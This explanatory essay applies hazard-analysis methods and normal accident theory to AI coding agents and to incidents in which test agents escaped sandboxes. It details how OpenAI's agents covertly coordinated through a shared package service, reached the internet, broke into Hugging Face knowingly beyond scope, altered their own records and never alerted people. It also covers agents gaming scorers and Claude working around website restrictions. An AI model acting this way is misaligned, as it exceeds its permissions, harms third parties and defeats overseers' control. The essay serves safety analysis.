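A hypothetical timeline shows how these causes combine. An agent adds a harmful change to the codebase at 10:00, and an automated system releases it to customers at 10:20. The warning takes 15 minutes to reach the safety team, which then needs another 15 minutes to get approval to stop the agent. The team stops it at 10:30, ten minutes after the release. Without one of these delays, the stop command would have come at 10:15, in time to block the release. A reviewer who checked the warning system and the approval procedure separately might reasonably have passed both.

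A more accurate monitor would not have helped, because the existing one had already detected the problem. The company could let whoever is on duty stop an agent without approval, or it could slow the agent down. One of the study's constraints requires the company to slow the agent or hold back its output whenever it outpaces its overseers, until they catch up. The company then loses some of the speed it wanted from an agent. A month after the study came out, OpenAI missed warnings when its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, a real example of how harmful delay can be.

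Mylius also examined a late shutdown and found a different cause. The staff responsible know that the agent has tried to send out company secrets, but they let it continue under closer watch because managers want the research finished and the security staff lack the authority to insist on a shutdown. A faster warning would make no difference. Carlucci and colleagues have a similar scenario, in which someone knows the safe action but would suffer consequences for taking it, though they link it to a safety team that never sends the stop command rather than one that sends it late.

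### Gaps in the published frameworks

Drawing a control structure requires knowing who may give which commands. Large AI companies publish safety frameworks that describe how they will test and restrict their models, and Carlucci and colleagues checked whether these documents contain enough information. They used a related method called STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis), which engineers normally apply to an early description of how a future system will operate. They wrote such a description for their generic company, using only published company documents and laws in force. Where these sources didn't specify who governed something, they recorded a gap instead of guessing.

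They recorded about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. The published documents describe technical restrictions, such as access controls and sandboxes, in much more detail than who is in charge of them. No document names anyone responsible for deciding what the model may access over time, assessing catastrophic risk, pausing the model when confidence in it drops, or reporting incidents to the regulator. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, requires the risk assessment and the incident reports, so outsiders might expect to be able to check who produces them.

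The documents also describe restrictions without saying who writes the rules behind them. For example, an agent may be allowed to run any command on an approved list without asking. If nobody is responsible for the list, it can grow through exceptions that each seem reasonable. Reviewers check each change to the code, but no one checks what the exceptions allow in combination.

The most striking gap is that the documents seem to name nobody who can pause or restrict a model already in use because staff have lost confidence in it. This omission is important because a company would need that authority in an emergency. The documents do name someone who may expand deployment by letting staff use a new model temporarily before a full audit is complete. According to the study, they name nobody who may reduce deployment, but its own list of controllers includes an executive safety officer whose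 decisions about scale include authorising *or restricting* deployment. The gap therefore looks smaller than the study suggests.

Carlucci and colleagues note that the companies may have such people but not have disclosed them. The gaps are therefore better evidence of what outsiders can verify than of how well any company is run. The researchers also planned a second pass, comparing each requirement with outside evidence such as whistleblower accounts and marking it as met, violated or unknown. They treat each unknown as something companies should disclose.

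### Ordinary variation and FRAM

Safeguards can also weaken while everyone does their job normally. To look for this, Carlucci and colleagues used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which Erik Hollnagel set out in a 2012 book.

An analyst using FRAM divides the work into functions, which are activities such as reviewing code. A function has up to six aspects. For code review, the input might be a proposed change and the output a decision to accept it. The precondition might be that automated tests have passed. The resource might be the reviewer's attention, the control might be the company's review policy, and the time might be a release deadline. Two functions are coupled when the output of one serves as the input, control or another aspect of the other.

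Every function's output varies a little in precision and timing. One reviewer reads each line, another skims, and the company may accept both. Such variation is usually harmless. Resonance occurs when ordinary variations in several coupled functions combine to produce a bad outcome, although no single function has failed.

The generic company has four functions that vary from task to task. A developer gives the agent work, the agent writes and runs code, reviewers and automated checks approve or reject the code, and a monitoring system scores the agent's activity for risk. Two more functions, the computing infrastructure and the company's policies, are treated as background. The researchers then asked what would happen if several functions were at the looser end of their acceptable range at the same time, and identified four patterns.

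The first is that controls can drift together. The company's policies shape all four activities, and over months people adjust them for sensible reasons. They grant exceptions to permissions, remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and keep the same review requirements as the number of changes grows. These choices come from the same pressures, mainly the wish to work faster and a growing trust in the agent, so nearly all of them loosen control. This drift is a realistic source of the shared cause that made five barriers so much weaker in the PocketOS arithmetic. The company would still have every barrier, but all of them would be more likely to fail on the same day.

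A model swap can suddenly create a similar gap if the company installs a more capable model while its monitoring is still tuned to the old one. Drift and model swaps can both lead to the mismatch between safeguards and abilities in the STPA example, but they need different checks. A company can test its monitoring before every upgrade, but there is no obvious date on which to test for drift.

Over time, the codebase fills with the agent's own work. The agent reads existing code before each new task, so its earlier changes influence later ones. Eventually it will have written many of the tests and much of the documentation that people use to judge what is normal. If it tends to make a particular mistake, the tests may contain the same mistake and fail to catch it. People would lose an independent check gradually and without anyone intending it, whereas Replit's agent concealed faults with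 invented data within days.

In the remaining pattern, the agent's explanation anchors the reviewer. The reviewer reads the agent's account of what the code does before or alongside the code itself. Reviewers then tend to confirm that the code matches the explanation instead of judging the code independently. Carlucci and colleagues argue that this affects careful reviewers too, so giving them more time would not solve it. A company could test the claim with little effort by planting the same fault in two copies of a change and removing the explanation from one.

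The researchers dropped two further patterns. One involved data leaking as a side effect of the agent's work, which they judged unrealistic given the company's safeguards. The other turned out to be a matter of ordinary software quality management. Reporting the dropped patterns makes the remaining four more credible, because it shows that the method did not confirm every pattern they put into it.

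### The evidence behind the findings

Carlucci and colleagues had no operational data, and they acknowledge that they have not confirmed any of their hazards or patterns at a real company. The lack of data weakens the FRAM results most, because Hollnagel designed the method to study work as people actually do it, usually by watching them, and public documents describe only how a company wants the work done. The drift pattern is plausible, but nobody outside the companies can say how many permission exceptions have accumulated or how old they are.

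The researchers suggest that regulators ask for that sort of figure, along with the time between a warning and an intervention and the number of agent changes per reviewer. They would publish only summaries and give the full data to an auditor in confidence, because some of the numbers would help an attacker. Figures collected over time would test the study better than an improved description of the safeguards would.

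The results also depend on who does the analysis. According to the study, other analysts would plausibly draw different control structures and find different hazards. Some of the study's own choices are open to question. Its table links the late stop command to three hazards, but not to the one about an agent that acts faster than people can intervene, which seems to fit best. The FRAM model leaves out reviewers' time because the researchers treated it as always available, yet the drift pattern depends on reviewers having too little of it. Neither choice overturns a finding, but both show why someone else should check the analysis, which is fairly easy because the method records each link.

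A language model generated about 250 loss scenarios, which the researchers checked, and another instance grouped them into the 35 general scenarios that the study publishes. Models also suggested couplings and patterns for the FRAM analysis. The researchers warn that using models may have skewed which scenarios they considered, and they describe the results as candidates, not a complete list. The problem would be more serious if a company used its own model to analyse that same model's hazards, because the system under evaluation would then influence the criteria for judging it, which is one of the study's eight hazards.

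Hazard analysis tools can introduce hazards of their own. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to software that uses a language model for hazard analysis. The hazards include a tampered system description that influences the whole analysis, and a report that is emailed before its errors are resolved.

Carlucci and colleagues chose not to rank their findings by risk, because likelihood estimates based on public documents would look more precise than they were. That is a fair reason, but it leaves a safety manager with eight hazards, 35 scenarios and four patterns, and no guidance on where to begin. Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking results by the losses they lead to, which requires no probabilities. This would hardly help here, since all eight hazards could damage the company's reputation and seven could make it lose control of its code. CAST left Replit with the same difficulty,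 although there the deletion had at least shown which weakness to address first.

### Agents that vary and agents that resist

Analysts using FRAM normally assume that technology is steady and that most variation comes from people. Carlucci and colleagues had to override this assumption for the AI agent, which varies as much as a person does, depending on the context and partly at random, while working at machine speed and without a colleague's sense of accountability. They suggest that FRAM may need a formal extension for components of this kind.

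FRAM also assumes that variation results from people and systems doing their best in imperfect conditions, and this assumption was harder to remove. If an agent deliberately adapted to get past the monitoring, its behaviour would no longer be ordinary variation, and its effects would not combine by chance. The four patterns can occur without such an agent, but a company that found no sign of any of them would have learned little about whether its agent was working against its controls.

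STPA works better here because it does not depend on the agent obeying. The 35 scenarios include an agent that finds a way around a restriction and feedback that is false. The December study goes further, with a table of prompts that includes an AI that behaves well during tests because it recognises them, and one that obeys commands only when they don't interfere with its own goals. An analyst can include such an agent in a scenario as easily as a slow approval procedure. But listing the scenario does not make it easier to prevent, and an agent that keeps trying may find a route that nobody listed.

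Neither study's control structure shows more than one agent. The December study covers one simple loop, in which people control a system that contains an AI, and explicitly excludes interactions between AI agents. The June study uses a control structure with a single coding agent for STPA, although elsewhere it describes agents in the company that work in parallel and share code and findings, and lists agents using each other to get past restrictions as a known risk. An analyst who relied on either diagram would see no arrow between agents, and so would have no prompt to ask what they might tell each other.

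The December study supports the June study on some points. It describes people who are too slow to control a fast system, and controls that degrade while an organisation grows complacent because it has had no accidents. It adds that a company may be unwilling to shut down a system it has come to depend on, even when it recognises the need to. This agreement is weaker evidence than it might seem, because Fillingham worked on both studies, Mylius commented on the June study, and both studies use the same handbook.

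*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) had already applied STPA to three other kinds of AI system: a linear regression that predicts sepsis in premature babies, a reinforcement learning system, and a text-to-image system. It found that STPA's main concepts and steps applied with a few adaptations, so the method probably carries over to AI in general. These cases are weaker evidence about agents, because an agent, unlike a regression that predicts sepsis, can look for ways around the people who use it.

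It is unclear whether STPA finds more than a group of experienced engineers would find in a few meetings. Carlucci and colleagues point out that tests of a model alone would not have revealed their results. This is true but unsurprising, because such tests don't examine approval procedures or review policies. Mylius compared STPA with an existing written argument for the safety of the same kind of deployment and identified causes that were not explicit in it. However, the argument was only a sketch, and Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same things. Leveson and Thomas, who developed STPA, say it has found everything the traditional methods found, and more, in every comparison so far, but those comparisons mostly concerned older technology.

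### STPA at Google

Google has the most relevant practical experience because it has applied STPA to software with no physical parts. *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, an article published by USENIX, describes a program that automatically reduced the computing quota of any internal service that was not using all of it. In 2021 the program received wrong figures about an important service and calculated a new quota far below what the service needed. It delayed the reduction for several weeks so that someone could object, but sent no notification. The reduction then took effect and caused a significant outage.

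In STPA terms, the program gave a command in the wrong situation because its feedback was false, and Google was in a hazardous state for weeks before it lost anything. The delay resembles the 48 hours Railway now waits before deleting a volume, except that Railway emails the customer's administrators. Delaying an agent's changes would likewise protect a company only if someone learned of them in time.

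Mylius reports that two Google engineers piloted STPA part-time for five months and identified defects whose early discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". This is the best available evidence that the method is worth the effort, although it is a judgement made in hindsight. Google's engineers later wrote that an analysis takes weeks and that their analyses had found hundreds of scenarios before any caused an outage. They don't say how many of those scenarios would ever have caused one.

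Teaching the method has been harder. Garrett Holthaus, a technical writer at Google, reports in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* that engineers found it difficult to draw a control structure at a useful level of detail, even in a two-day workshop. Only about half of those who registered for a later three-day workshop attended, and most of those who did attend did not go on to analyse their own systems. Google has persisted, and *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice* (Thomas, Klein and Holthaus, March 2026) still teaches the method with examples from software outages.

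Holthaus found that people did retain one idea, the loop of commands and feedback. Software developers usually think hard about the commands their program sends but little about the feedback it receives, and drawing the loops often revealed something missing. An AI company could get the same benefit in an afternoon by listing what its safety team can stop, who would tell the team to stop it, and how long that message would take to arrive.

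A full analysis takes more work, and a company would have to revisit it with every new model. Mylius expects the company to be able to reuse much of it, because the control structure shows which commands a change affects. The losses and most of the diagram would probably stay the same when the model changes, but people's beliefs about the agent's abilities might no longer be accurate, and those beliefs determine whether the safeguards still match the model.

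## The Hugging Face break-in and normal accident theory

Both hazard analyses of coding agents left out communication between agents, which soon proved important in a real incident. In July 2026, hundreds of agents that OpenAI was testing worked together to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone, but the agents had been leaving one another messages since May, and staff had noticed several signs of this. Charles Perrow's normal accident theory explains accidents by unexpected interactions between the parts of a system, so it seems to fit this incident. The theory also holds that such accidents are unavoidable in the long run. That claim is harder to accept here because there had been weeks of warnings.

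### From the first message to the break-in

Most of the dates come from OpenAI's 26 August technical report on the incident. During training and testing, each agent ran in a sandbox, and many sandboxes had no internet access. Agents could still get software packages from an internal service that fetched them from outside. Many agents shared this service, so one agent could find what another had left there.

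On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't reach, so it left a note on the service asking other agents to upload it. The next day, other agents found notes like this and added their own, and the service gradually became a message board. By 26 May, agents had also found a way to reach the internet through it. Around the same time, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the board and agents going online without permission.

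On 27 June, a security monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to agents taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can break into software through a specified flaw. They saw that the agents were using the service as a message board and as a route through the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

The agents used the service so heavily that it failed late on 4 July. The next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders took it offline, closed the route to administrator control and switched to a fresh copy, which erased the messages. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders directing this response did not know about the message board or its significance.

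Security tests resumed on 7 July. By the end of the next day, agents had found a new way to leave messages and a new route to the internet. On 10 July, one of them found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and shared them. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own commands on 41 Hugging Face servers, copied private code and data, and gained administrator access to parts of the company's systems.

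Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its own data. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI did not learn of its agents' role until a week after the event. It found out partly by luck. By 19 July, agents had turned to OpenAI's own network and set off another alert. While investigating that alert, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and on 20 July they linked the agents to the break-in.

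### The agents and their motive

OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

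Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. Within hours of finding one another, they worked out how to produce the right answers by other means, but they believed an automated scorer would review their work and fail them for cheating. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked, not to steal answers. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check they were worried about, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

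OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions. The two motives overlapped: of 100 agents METR examined that joined in the busiest period, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' attempts. These counts are rough because METR had six days on site and over a thousand very long transcripts, so it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read most of them.

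METR also found that many agents, including all the main coordinators it had identified, stopped running early on 12 July, but it could not establish why. If they had kept running, the attack might have gone further. METR's remit did not cover the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and response, so the account of who at OpenAI noticed what, and when, comes mostly from OpenAI itself.

### Linear, complex, loose and tight

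Perrow developed his theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and set it out in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He classified systems by how their parts interact and how tightly those parts are coupled.

In a system with linear interactions, the parts affect one another in a sequence that people expect and can see. When a machine on an assembly line breaks down, for example, operators can tell which station will run out of work. In a system with complex interactions, parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned or that operators cannot observe directly, often because one part serves several purposes.

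Coupling is about slack. In a tightly coupled system, processes cannot wait, steps must happen in a fixed order and there are few substitutes, so trouble spreads before anyone can step in. In a loosely coupled system, people can pause, change the order or find a replacement. Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, give an example of each combination:

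| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Loose coupling** | Most manufacturing | Universities |
| **Tight coupling** | Rail transport | Nuclear plants |

Normal accidents happen in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity prevents operators from understanding what is going wrong, and tight coupling leaves them no time to find out. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the way the system is built, not because they happen often.

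At Three Mile Island, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but maintenance staff had left their valves closed, so no water got through. Pressure in the reactor rose and a relief valve opened, as it should have, but then it stuck open. A control-room light suggested that the valve had closed, because the light showed the signal sent to the valve, not its position. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. A misleading gauge reading led the operators to think that the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted. Each fault was small, and the operators' actions made sense given what their instruments showed.

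Perrow argued that safeguards can themselves cause accidents, because every alarm, backup or automatic shutdown adds parts that can interact with the rest of the system in ways nobody planned. One of his cases was the Fermi reactor near Detroit. In 1966 a metal plate that its designers had added for safety came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

OpenAI's package service is a good modern example. It was partly a safeguard, because agents using it did not have to contact public software sites directly. But it also connected agents that were supposed to be isolated and gave them an indirect route to the internet.

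### The evaluation on Perrow's grid

In early 2023, Bianchi and colleagues also placed AI on the grid as complex but not yet tightly coupled, because few systems fed one model's output into another. They expected the coupling to tighten. They also thought that AI systems could not yet take on tasks they had not been designed for, which was reasonable then but is clearly no longer true.

OpenAI's system is hard to place because it did not stay in one corner:

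| Stage | Interactions | Coupling | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| As designed | Linear | Loose | Each agent worked alone, and staff could stop one without affecting the others |
| 12 May to 10 July | Complex | Loose | A shared service connected the agents, and few people knew, but staff could still pause the tests |
| 11 to 13 July | Complex | Tight | Agents shared discoveries at once and went from one server to administrator access on several clusters in under 13 hours |

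The middle row covers almost the whole history. Eight weeks passed between the first message and the restart on 7 July. Staff could have stopped the tests at any point and lost little except time, and they did pause some of them in early July. In Perrow's terms, this puts the system next to universities, where people can avoid accidents because they have time to notice a problem and deal with it. Even during the break-in, the coupling was tight mainly for Hugging Face, which could not switch off the test. OpenAI could have switched it off if it had known.

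Someone else could reasonably fill in the table differently. Bianchi and colleagues define coupling by how connected and interdependent the parts are, without mentioning time. By that definition, the system became tightly coupled in May.

Perrow also assumed that the parts of a system, such as valves, stay where engineers put them. Here, the interactions were complex largely because of what OpenAI's agents did. The agents sought each other out because contact was useful to them, and when staff erased the message board, they built another.

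### "A rare and unexpected confluence"

OpenAI's explanation of the incident closely resembles Perrow's account of normal accidents. It describes "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, models that kept working on them for a very long time, and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. None of these is dangerous alone. An impossible task usually ends in a failed attempt, persistence is useful in a long project, and OpenAI trains its models to collaborate when it gives them a tool for it.

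The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) argues outright that the break-in was a normal accident. It compares the break-in to the Morris worm, a graduate student's program that got out of control in 1988 and disabled about a tenth of the internet. The worm led to the founding of the first computer emergency response team, and the article suggests treating such accidents as a gift when they are small enough to learn from. Perrow's *Normal Accidents* sorts technologies into those to abandon, those to restrict and those to tolerate while improving them, so the article is wrong to claim that he never considered that a society might prefer to live with normal accidents.

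There is good evidence that the three causes worked together. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents with more room to reason were also more likely to use the board.

But this evidence also makes the word "rare" doubtful, because each of the three causes made the next more likely. An impossible task kept an agent searching, persistence prolonged the search, and a longer search was more likely to lead to the board. As with the shared failures at PocketOS, multiplying the probabilities as if they were independent would badly underestimate the risk. OpenAI had also trained the research model for both persistence and collaboration, so it is odd to treat their appearance together as a coincidence.

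The size of the test made an accident even more likely. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents after the restart. Suppose, for illustration, that each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of setting up a message board, and that 20,000 agents run independently. The chance that at least one sets up a board is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^20,000, or about 86%. One agent is enough, because others can then find the board. On the main board, 53 agents had posted within three hours of the first message.

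An event can therefore be very rare for a single agent and nearly certain across the whole test. Perrow similarly argued that an unlikely combination of events will eventually occur if a system runs long enough. The scale of the test therefore supports his theory better than it supports OpenAI's description of the incident as an outlier.

### Eight weeks of warnings

The main evidence against calling the accident normal is that OpenAI had warning signs weeks earlier, as Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. Staff saw the message board and the internet access in late May, saw the board again on 27 June, and on 5 July found that agents had taken over an internal system. Staff could have recognized from these signs that the isolation wasn't working, without predicting an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered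 an earlier response".

Two other theories deal with warnings better than Perrow's does. The British sociologist Barry Turner studied official inquiries for *Man-Made Disasters* (1978) and found that most disasters had a long incubation period, in which signs of danger built up but nobody put them together. The information was split among different people, or people were busy with a more obvious problem, which Turner called a decoy. In 1966, for example, a heap of colliery waste slid onto a school and houses in Aberfan, Wales, and killed 144 people. Residents had complained earlier about one type of fine waste, and they thought the danger had been dealt with when the coal board agreed to stop dumping it there.

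OpenAI's response to the outage follows this pattern closely. The responders competently fixed the takeover of the package service, which was a familiar security problem, but the agents' much less familiar tendency to seek one another out persisted. The team that saw the board in May, the responders who saw it in June and the leaders who dealt with the outage in July each had part of the information. OpenAI now says that agents' behaviour can fall between its usual categories of safety and security incident, and that recognising it may take several specialist teams.

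The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a different process in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers kept finding damage that the design did not allow for in the booster rockets' rubber seals. Each time, the shuttle had returned safely, so they analysed the damage and judged the risk acceptable. Damage that would once have alarmed them came to seem routine. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, and argued that it happened while people were following the rules.

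The decision on 27 June looks similar, because the responders understood roughly what the agents were doing and still let the test run. But one decision doesn't show that standards had shifted. An investigator would need to know whether staff had seen agents escape before and come to expect it. OpenAI describes reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to earn a high score, as a common problem that it constantly patches. Someone who had seen a lot of harmless cheating might well have taken the June alert for more of the same, but there is no public evidence that anyone did. Turner's theory fits what is known, but an investigator would need internal records to tell whether Vaughan's applies.

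Warnings and unexpected interactions can also occur together. According to Reason magazine, Vaughan cites Perrow and believes that NASA's complexity and tight coupling make it prone to accidents. The shuttle Columbia was lost in 2003, again after warnings from engineers, and Vaughan found the same organisational causes as before. Perrow's theory can explain why a system keeps producing surprises, while Turner's or Vaughan's can explain why its managers fail to act on them.

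### Foreseeable harm

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. Wells (2026) reports in the Wall Street Journal article *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* that the state considers the attack foreseeable because OpenAI's model testing was flawed and lacked proper oversight. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack the "predictable result" of a culture that put growth before safety and said it was one of "80 known incidents". He refused to "pass off the blame to machines". Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) adds that the state accuses the company of making deceptive claims about safety.

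No court has ruled on these allegations, and OpenAI says it has improved safety since the summer. The 80 incidents could be important evidence of normalisation if they include earlier escapes that staff had come to accept, but they would matter much less if most became known only afterwards.

Calling an accident "normal" is a weak defence. Perrow thought nobody could predict the exact combination of events, but he was quite sure people could predict that some such accident would happen, so a company that accepts his theory has, if anything, less excuse for being surprised. In negligence cases, courts usually require only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not each step leading to it. OpenAI was testing how well agents could break into software, with some safeguards turned off. It could have foreseen that they might break into something outside the test, even if it never thought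 of Hugging Face.

### A systems failure, and agents that knew

Several critics think the words "rogue" and "normal" both let OpenAI off too lightly. In *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, Recorded Future, which sells security intelligence, accepts that OpenAI may have needed to remove some behavioural safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It argues that OpenAI should then have strengthened its other controls, with stricter isolation and automatic termination when an agent crossed a boundary. This is hard to dispute, and OpenAI's plans now include much of what it recommends.

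In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, Haldar calls the incident a systems problem more than an alignment problem and blames basic lapses in monitoring and engineering. Eryk Salvaggio goes further in Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue* and wrongly claims that OpenAI did not monitor the test at all. Monitoring produced the June alert. OpenAI needed both better monitoring and someone who would act on what it found.

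Salvaggio's better point is that nearly all of the 1,200 agents were copies of one model, so they weren't 1,200 independent minds. They were likely to make the same mistakes, which made them poor checks on one another. METR looked at 533 agents already on the message board when the attack began and found that over 90% quickly joined in.

METR found that the agents' instructions limited them to one specified flaw in the target software, and that they often acknowledged this limit in their reasoning even as they exceeded it. One noted that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few agents held back. One declined to take part because it judged the activity malicious, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher under false pretences, although both the veto and the plan came from agents that were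 using a hacked system. In about 1,300 transcripts, METR found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, and none in which one did. Some agents also altered records of their own actions.

The agents knew what the limits were and carried on anyway, which is a serious problem for Perrow's theory and for the critics who see only a systems failure. The operators at Three Mile Island, by contrast, did the wrong thing because their instruments misled them. Better isolation would have contained the agents, but its absence does not explain why so few of them stopped.

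Experts disagree about whether that makes them rogue. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, says the model was asked to do something and did it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, thinks "rogue" is fair if it means behaviour far beyond what OpenAI intended, rather than a malicious goal. Hobbhahn's view fits the evidence better, given how clear the instructions were, although OpenAI later found that the same kind of behaviour was far rarer in its production harness.

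### Objections to normal accident theory

Critics have long complained that there is no agreed way to measure complexity or coupling, and the difficulty of placing OpenAI's system on the grid is an example. An analyst who already knows an accident happened can nearly always find enough of both to fit the theory. The claim that accidents are unavoidable "in the long run" is also impossible to refute, since a plant with a perfect record may not have run for long enough.

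Researchers can test a weaker version of the theory by comparing similar systems. Frederick Wolf did this with oil refineries in 2001 and found that the more complex ones had more accidental releases of hazardous substances. His finding supports the idea that complexity raises the risk of accidents, but it doesn't show that they are inevitable. If companies published the figures, a similar study could compare AI tests in which agents share a service with tests in which they share nothing.

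Another objection is that very few accidents qualify. Perrow himself later excluded Chernobyl, Bhopal and Challenger, which he attributed to more ordinary failures, but Bianchi and colleagues say Chernobyl unfolded much as he had outlined. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins questioned even the original case in *Was Three Mile Island a "Normal Accident"?* (2001). In 1977 the same type of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there also cut back the emergency cooling. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors wrote a warning, but it never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

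"Normal" is better treated as a matter of degree. If earlier warnings disqualified an accident, Three Mile Island would not be a normal accident either, and the theory would apply to almost no accidents. In May, at least, the connection between OpenAI's agents was the kind of surprise Perrow had in mind, but by 7 July it should no longer have been a surprise.

Perrow's most optimistic critics studied organisations that seemed to avoid the accidents he expected. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, of the University of California, Berkeley, began observing air traffic controllers, a nuclear plant and US Navy aircraft carriers. They called these high-reliability organisations. Staff trained constantly, reported small errors and handed decisions to whoever was closest to the problem. On a carrier, even the most junior person on the flight deck was expected to halt operations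 if something looked unsafe.

Scott Sagan tested the two views against each other in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of accidents with American nuclear weapons. The weapons had an excellent public safety record, but Sagan found many near misses that the organisations involved had played down or failed to learn from. An outsider can therefore mistake good luck and poor reporting for high reliability. Carrier crews also repeat the same operations thousands of times with equipment they know well, whereas an AI company tests a new and more capable model every few months.

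The high-reliability research is still useful as advice. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff seem to have treated continuing the test as the default, whereas an aircraft carrier's crew would have stopped unless they had a reason to continue. OpenAI has since moved towards the carrier's rule and now expects its teams to respond to the most serious alerts by pausing the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

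### OpenAI's repairs

Perrow's warning about safeguards gives a way to judge OpenAI's other repairs. Some simplify the system by removing parts through which agents could reach one another. The company removed the package service from its research sandboxes and cut off most of their outbound connections. Other repairs add parts, including more sensors, tripwires, layers of network controls and models that read the agents' reasoning. OpenAI also wants tests to shut down automatically if nobody answers an alert.

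Safety additions can still cause harm. A monitoring tool needs wide access, which makes it worth attacking. On 19 July, agents that had broken into OpenAI's network gained access to 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's monitoring tool.

Perrow nevertheless overstated the point. Nancy Leveson and colleagues argued in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009) that he concentrated on redundancy and neglected simpler ways to make a system safer, such as removing a hazard or loosening the coupling. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions is a very simple way to loosen the coupling. OpenAI's automatic shutdown could also loosen it, as long as the shutdown stays independent of the agents it is meant to stop.

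### Agents that make an outage worse

Lorin Hochstein expects the next bad surprise to come from agents that are trying to help. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, he responds to engineer Boris Tane's proposal that companies let agents handle outages first and call a person only when they get stuck. The agents would need permission to change live systems without human approval. Hochstein thinks this approach will often work.

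Eventually, though, an outage will be too complicated for the agents. Tane expects them to recognise this and hand over to people. Hochstein is more worried that they will attempt a repair, make the outage worse and keep trying. When people join in, they will have to understand the original fault, everything the agents have changed and what the agents are likely to do next. They may also have to work against agents that are still making repairs.

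Hochstein argues that complex control systems contribute to the worst failures, and cites the crashes of Air France flight 447 and the Boeing 737 MAX. He was struck by how OpenAI's agents pursued their goals in ways that no human colleague would. He thinks more capable models may be harder to predict, even as they solve more problems.

The forecast fits Perrow's theory well. The operators at Three Mile Island made their accident worse because they misread it, and an agent misled by the same gauge could do the same in seconds. A system that people can normally pause would become tightly coupled when they needed time to think. PocketOS has already had a small accident of this kind, when its agent deleted the database while trying to fix a credential problem.

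People make this mistake too. A reader of Hochstein's post brought up Knight Capital, a trading firm whose software began placing unwanted orders in 2012. Its engineers removed the new code from the servers where it was working correctly, which spread the fault to those servers. Agents might avoid some errors of this kind, and could end many routine outages before they grow. But a company that relies on them should notify a person as soon as an agent begins its first repair, and give that person a way to stop the agent that doesn't depend on its cooperation.

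## Claude's actions on live websites and barriers that an agent works around

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unrequested actions on real websites and servers during evaluations and the company's own use. In most of the cases, Claude could not complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. None of the cases did much damage, but they raise a problem for accident models, because investigators usually picture a hazard meeting each barrier once, while an agent that keeps going can meet the same barrier many times and try something different each time.

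### The October review

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts the cases into four groups, in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required an access token or a fee, or got around limits in its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House.

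Most of the cases came from a transcript review that began in July, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*. Anthropic started with its cybersecurity evaluations, in which a model attacks a test system and is not supposed to have internet access. It then widened the search to other runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, including tests that deliberately allow it. It first looked for security incidents as serious as those it had disclosed on 30 July and 9 September, found none, and then looked for milder cases. In October it was still checking a larger pool of transcripts, its internal use of Claude, and training environments with internet access.

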